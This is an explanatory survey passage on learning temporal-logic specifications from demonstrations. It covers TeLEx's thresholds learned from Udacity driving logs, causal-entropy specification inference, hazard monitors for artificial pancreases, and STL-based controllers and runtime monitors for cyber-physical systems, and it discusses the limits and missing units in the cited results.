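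Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, develop the idea of clarifying questions much further, using yes-or-no labels in place of demonstrations. Their program constructs a trace that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects, and a teacher answers whether the trace is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate. With a simulated teacher, the program identified all 36 target formulas when it compared every remaining candidate, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. When the traces could be any sequence of events, it needed an average of 6.2 questions beyond the ten traces labelled at the start. The guarantee holds only if the answers are correct and the target is in the class of formulas that the program searches.

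### Bad luck and larger pools

The 2018 paper aims to handle uncertain environments, but its likelihood does so poorly. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia explain in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019), a follow-up that Jha did not co-author, that the model suits only environments without chance, or agents that fix all their actions in advance. Multiplying by p/q changes the probability of whole traces, including the parts that depend on chance, so the model describes an agent that gets favorable chance outcomes more often than the environment allows.

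Their replacement, maximum causal entropy, lets each action depend only on what has already happened. The calculation works backwards from the end of a run, averaging over the possible outcomes where chance decides and giving more probability to actions with better prospects where the agent decides.

They compared the two models on a single failed demonstration, in which a robot tries to reach a charger without touching lava but wind pushes it off course. The 2018 likelihood uses only the fact that the run failed. With an assumed success rate of 90 per cent, it multiplies the probability of the trace by 0.1/(1−q), where q is the probability that random actions succeed. This factor is less than 1 whenever q is below 0.9. The 2018 model ranked the intended task below "true", "avoid lava" alone and "recharge" alone. The causal model accounts for what the robot was trying to do at each step,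 and made the intended task more than three times as likely as any of these alternatives.

In a larger test, the agent had ten time steps and a 1-in-32 chance of slipping left at each move. One of the six demonstrations failed because the agent kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time. The full task specification still scored 27 nats above "true", and the same specification without the lava rule came second at 15.

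Both models assume that the recordings are accurate. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) treats each recorded trace as a group of possible traces that differ from it in a limited number of places. The formula must fit at least one trace from most groups. The method also needs examples of bad behaviour.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia scored only eight formulas and left open how to search for candidates and how to set the prior. The shortcut from 2018 no longer works, because a narrower specification isn't always more likely when chance affects outcomes. Ruling out alternatives can make the agent's choices look either more sensible or riskier.

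Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, again without Jha, replace the fixed pool with all deterministic finite automata, simple machines that read a trace step by step and end by accepting or rejecting it. Their prior favours small automata, which counteracts the overfitting. The search repeats these steps:

1. Pick a small automaton that agrees with the current set of labelled paths, which is empty at first.
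2. Find a point where the demonstrator's behaviour would be surprising if that automaton were the task.
3. Sample another path the agent could have taken from that point, and reverse the label that the automaton gives it.
4. Add the relabelled path to the set, and occasionally return to an earlier set that gave a better automaton.

For example, if the task were only "recharge and avoid lava", a wet robot's detour to a drying tile would be surprising. The program therefore marks the direct path to the charger as unacceptable, and the next automaton must reject it. These negative examples are hypothetical, so the method doesn't need demonstrations of a robot failing the task.

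The researchers tested the search on an 8×8 grid. Given the recharge and lava rules, it found a probable automaton from one unfinished demonstration in fewer than six rounds. Given no rules, it learned from two complete demonstrations that a robot that has been in water must dry off before recharging. Both times, it found better automata sooner than a search that tried automata in order of size or one that chose the points at random. The learned automata still differed from the true task in ways that had little or no effect on behaviour on that map. If a task forbids a kind of tile that the map doesn't contain, no demonstration on that map can reveal the rule.

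## Using learned formulas as checkable requirements

TeLEx's most realistic test used a real car. Udacity, an online education company, had published driving logs for a competition in autonomous driving. Jha and colleagues took one recording, 221 seconds and 13,205 samples from a Lincoln MKZ on El Camino Real, a major road in the San Francisco Bay Area. They wrote five templates relating speed, steering angle and steering torque, each with one unknown threshold. TeLEx returned these formulas, which apply throughout the drive:

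| Whenever | Learned condition | Robustness | Run time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the angle is at least 0.2 either way | speed is at most 22.01 | 0.004 | 8.64 |
| the torque is at least 1.6 either way | speed is at most 23.64 | 0.005 | 10.12 |
| the angle is at least 0.06 | torque is at least −1.06 | 0.003 | 7.30 |
| the angle is at most −0.06 | torque is at most 1.25 | 0.002 | 5.00 |
| the torque is zero or negative | the angle is at most 0.01 at some moment in the next 0.12 seconds | 0.002 | 46.59 |

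The first two describe slowing down for turns. The next two limit late, sharp corrections, and the last is meant to rule out turning too slowly.

The paper prints the 0.12 seconds as 1.2e8, with no unit. A sample of Udacity's logs that olivercameron (2016) posted on GitHub has 19-digit Unix timestamps, which are in nanoseconds. In nanoseconds, the paper's other time bound, 2.2e11, is 220 seconds, the length of the drive. The paper doesn't give a unit for speed either. A limit of 22.01 is about 79 km/h if the log uses metres per second and 35 km/h if it uses miles per hour, so nobody could enforce the formula without knowing the unit.

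The low robustness is weaker evidence of tight thresholds than it looks. The first formula amounts to "not turning, or slow enough", so its robustness at any moment is the larger of two margins. If the car once took a gentle bend at a speed of 28 with the angle peaking at 0.197, the margin for "not turning" was 0.003 at that peak, and the formula's robustness can't exceed 0.003 whether the speed limit is 22 or 25. A better check is to find the highest speed among logged samples with an angle of at least 0.2. That speed is the tightest possible limit, found without any optimisation, and similar calculations work for the other four templates. TeLEx's search is more useful for templates with several unknowns that affect one another.

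The other experiment simulated two agents guarding a 10-by-10 grid. Intruders appear at eight points on the edge, never more than two at a time, and each agent heads for the nearest intruder. From 1,000 simulated steps, TeLEx learned that the agents neutralise every intruder within 39.001 steps and stay at least 4.998 apart. Jha and colleagues call the separation an emergent property because the agents have no rule for avoiding each other.

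But the protocol as described permits a collision. The agents start at opposite corners, (0,0) and (10,10). If a single intruder appears at (10,0), it is ten units from each agent, and both go there. Either the simulator has a further rule or this never happened in the 1,000 steps. In both cases the learned formula correctly describes the run, but it may be false as a statement about the protocol.

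### From description to requirement

Jha and colleagues suggest three uses for formulas learned from driving: judging whether a driving style is too cautious or too risky, comparing autonomous systems, and extracting relations from good manual driving to enforce on an autonomous car. Comparing systems is the least demanding use. TeLEx can fit the same template to logs from two cars driving the same route. If the learned speed limit in turns is 22 for one car and 26 for the other, the cars did drive differently, though each number depends on one extreme moment and may change on the next drive. Judging either car too risky requires a standard from outside this comparison.

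Bartocci and colleagues define specification mining as learning "likely system properties" from observed behaviour. Such a property is only a description, and enforcing it as a requirement is much more demanding, because one has to assume that the recorded behaviour was good, that it covered the relevant situations, that the template expressed the right kind of property, and that the observed limit is close to the safe limit.

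TeLEx does not check the quality of the driving. In the first formula, the fastest moment in any turn sets the limit for the whole log, so one reckless turn loosens the rule. The robustness can still be close to zero when this happens, so someone has to review the drive. The methods for learning from demonstrations tolerate some failures, but they infer the driver's intent, which may itself be unsafe.

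Coverage depends partly on the number of drives recorded. Suppose a fleet operator records the highest turning speed on each of n comparable drives and uses the largest value as the limit. The next drive is as likely as any of the others to have the highest value, so it breaks the limit with probability 1/(n+1). With one drive, as in the Udacity test, the probability is one in two, and reducing it to one in a thousand takes 999 drives. Running TeLEx again on new logs can help by showing whether a threshold is still changing. But the calculation holds only for comparable drives, and someone has to decide whether drives in rain, at night or on a motorway are comparable.

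The templates also have gaps. The last formula is supposed to check that negative torque reduces the steering angle, but it also holds if the angle was already below 0.01 and never changed. The first formula sets one speed limit for every angle above 0.2, so a hairpin gets the same limit as a moderate bend. No choice of threshold fixes either problem. An engineer can at least find these problems by reading the formulas, which is harder with a neural network trained on the same log.

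Even with good, varied driving and a sensible template, the tightest formula describes the driver's habits. A cautious driver may stay well below the speed at which the car would skid, and enforcing that driver's limit would forbid safe speeds. Enforcing a learned limit could also be dangerous. The third formula forbids strong torque against the direction in which the wheel is turned, which a driver might need to avoid a pedestrian while turning. An ordinary log contains few emergencies, so the formula has no exception for them. TeLEx has no information about what lies beyond the observed limit, so that information has to come from physics, tests or examples of things going wrong.

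### Thresholds learned from hazards

Simulation can supply those examples without hurting anyone. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, who are outside Jha's group, used simulation to build a safety monitor for artificial pancreases used by people with type 1 diabetes. An artificial pancreas measures blood glucose, calculates how much insulin the patient needs and delivers it with a pump. The monitor checks each command before it reaches the pump.

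The templates came from a hazard analysis, a structured search for commands that could do harm in some situations. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death, and too little damages tissue over time. The researchers wrote twelve STL rules from these two hazards. Under one rule, the controller must not reduce the dose if glucose is above target and rising while the insulin still active in the body is falling and below a threshold. People chose the variables and structure of the rules, and the program learned the thresholds.

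To get data, they injected faults into the controller software, such as frozen inputs or a dose stuck at its maximum. They simulated 20 virtual patients, ten on each of two simulators, with 882 faults per patient and runs of about twelve hours. A hazard followed in 34 per cent of the runs on one simulator and 39 per cent on the other. The program then set each threshold so that the rule just covered the hazardous examples.

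TeLEx uses good traces to look for the strictest rule that still permits everything seen, while Zhou and colleagues use hazardous traces to look for the most permissive rule that still forbids every known bad case. If both sets of traces are representative, the safe limit lies between the two results, and a wide gap means the data don't determine the limit precisely. A loose threshold makes a TeLEx formula too lenient, but it makes Zhou and colleagues' monitor raise more alarms.

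The monitor did well in simulation, with F1 scores of 0.97 on one simulator and 0.98 on the other. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of hazards caught, and its maximum is 1. The abstract's gain of "up to 1.4 times" is measured against a weak baseline, a monitor based on general medical guidelines that raised false alarms on 99 per cent of the safe samples from the second simulator and scored 0.41. The same twelve rules without learned thresholds scored 0.84 and 0.87, and comparing against them is a fairer measure of what learning contributed.

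The researchers then let the monitor replace unsafe commands, stopping insulin when there was too much and giving a fixed maximum dose when there was too little. This prevented 54 per cent of the hazards and caused eight new ones. The best machine-learning monitor in that test prevented 40 per cent and caused 227 new ones. A pump can't remove insulin from the body, which limits what any such monitor can do.

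When the researchers learned the thresholds from fault-free runs alone, the monitor gave no alert in 9 per cent of the hazardous simulations. Adding the faulty data raised the F1 score by 8.5 per cent, so the fault-free runs were informative but not sufficient. The researchers also learned thresholds from 70 per cent of the patients and tested them on the rest. For the three patients they report, the monitor missed between 21 and 28 per cent of hazards, compared with at most 2 per cent when it used each patient's own thresholds. A limit learned from one driver or one car may transfer just as badly. The test faults also came from the same generator as the training faults, so the scores are weak evidence of how the monitor would handle kinds of failure that nobody thought to inject.

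### The dispute over the loss function

Zhou and colleagues considered using TeLEx's score to set their thresholds, but report that the results are not tight enough without manual adjustment. In preliminary tests on the monitor shared by all patients, the search with TeLEx's score didn't always converge, and the finished monitor was less accurate. They give no figures for this comparison. Their replacement is a loss, a quantity to minimise, averaged over the hazardous examples:

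loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))

Here r is the distance between an example and the threshold, and it must not be negative. The loss is 0.5 at r = 0, falls to 0.375 at r = 0.5, and then rises, so the best threshold for a single example is half a unit away from it. For any β above about 3, TeLEx's peak is closer to the example. By this measure the new loss is looser than TeLEx's, and it has no setting to tighten it.

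With many examples, the requirement that r must not be negative mainly determines the threshold. Suppose there are two examples, at 1 and 3, and the threshold must not exceed either. The example at 3 pulls the threshold up more strongly than the example at 1 pushes it down, so it stops at exactly 1, the tightest value allowed. Minimising the plain average distance under the same constraint would give the same answer. The half-unit gap returns when all the examples lie within about half a unit of one another. Its importance depends on the scale. Half a milligram of glucose per decilitre is negligible, but half a unit of active insulin might not be, and the paper doesn't state what that unit is.

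The complaint is partly fair because TeLEx users do have to choose β. The convergence problem probably arises because TeLEx's score is almost flat far from the data. At a distance of 100, its slope is about 0.0001, which gives little guidance to a search that follows the slope. The new loss has a slope close to 1 at that distance, so the search returns toward the data from almost any starting point.

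### Controllers and monitors built on stated requirements

Once people have settled on an STL requirement, software can use it to choose a system's actions or to monitor them. Jha has worked on both, using formulas written by hand.

A self-driving car never knows exactly where an obstacle is, so no controller can guarantee "always stay clear of the obstacle". *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic* (Jha, Raman and colleagues, 2018) extends STL so that its smallest formulas can be statements about probability, such as "the probability of being clear of the obstacle is at least 99 per cent". The user sets the permitted risk, and the program computes control inputs that satisfy the whole formula while minimizing a quantity such as fuel use or distance.

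It does this by turning each probability into a safety margin. Suppose the permitted risk is 1 per cent and the formula involves ten uncertain boundaries. The program gives each boundary a tenth of the risk, 0.1 per cent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the car must then stay 3.09 standard deviations from each estimated boundary, compared with 2.33 if there were only one. Adding up the separate risks overstates the total, so the plans are safer than required. In a simulated map with a permitted risk of 1 per cent, the planned path hit something in 8 of 10,000 trials, or 0.08 per cent. A refinement gives more of the risk to the boundaries that constrain the route. In one example, this shortened the path by 6 per cent without raising the total risk.

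The logic limits the risk at each moment, so the risk over a whole trip can be higher. A limit of 0.1 per cent at each of 100 steps guarantees only that the total risk is at most 10 per cent. TeLEx could suggest a distance for such a formula, but a log of good driving can't show how much risk people will accept.

In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), Lin, Dutta and colleagues, including Jha, use STL to warn of violations before they happen. Many existing monitors raise an alarm when a neural network receives inputs unlike its training data. The new monitor instead checks the safety requirement itself, because unfamiliar conditions aren't always unsafe. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, changes to the pole and to gravity often made the motion very unlike the training runs while the controller still kept the pole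 up.

A neural network predicts the next five positions of the car from the last five, and the monitor computes the robustness of the formula on that prediction. It raises an alarm if the result is smaller than a correction based on recent prediction errors. The correction grows after a large error and shrinks slowly otherwise, so that in the long run it is large enough 90 per cent of the time, whatever the conditions. This guarantee applies only on average, so the misses may fall at the most dangerous moments. It is also weaker over short runs. With the published settings, the guaranteed rate is only about 80 per cent after 200 steps, the length of the longest runs in one of the two experiments.

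One simple formula required a small simulated car in a corridor to stay more than 0.3 metres from the walls, and another required a race car to stay more than 5.4 metres from other vehicles. Lin and colleagues took these distances from the reward functions used to train the controllers. In the corridor, they removed five of the car's 21 laser range readings. A monitor that relied on the prediction alone caught 48 per cent of the coming violations. With the correction, and a predictor retrained on cases it had got badly wrong, the monitor caught 94 per cent, and 76 per cent of its alarms were right. On the race track with five other vehicles, the monitor caught 98 per cent, but about four alarms in ten were false. In both experiments, the monitor received the true positions of the car and the obstacles even when the controller's sensors were faulty.

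A formula taken directly from TeLEx would work poorly with this monitor. The Udacity drive comes within 0.004 of violating the speed limit for turns, so any correction larger than that would set off an alarm during the same drive TeLEx learned the limit from. An engineer would first have to loosen the limit, and couldn't tell from the log how far it can safely be loosened.
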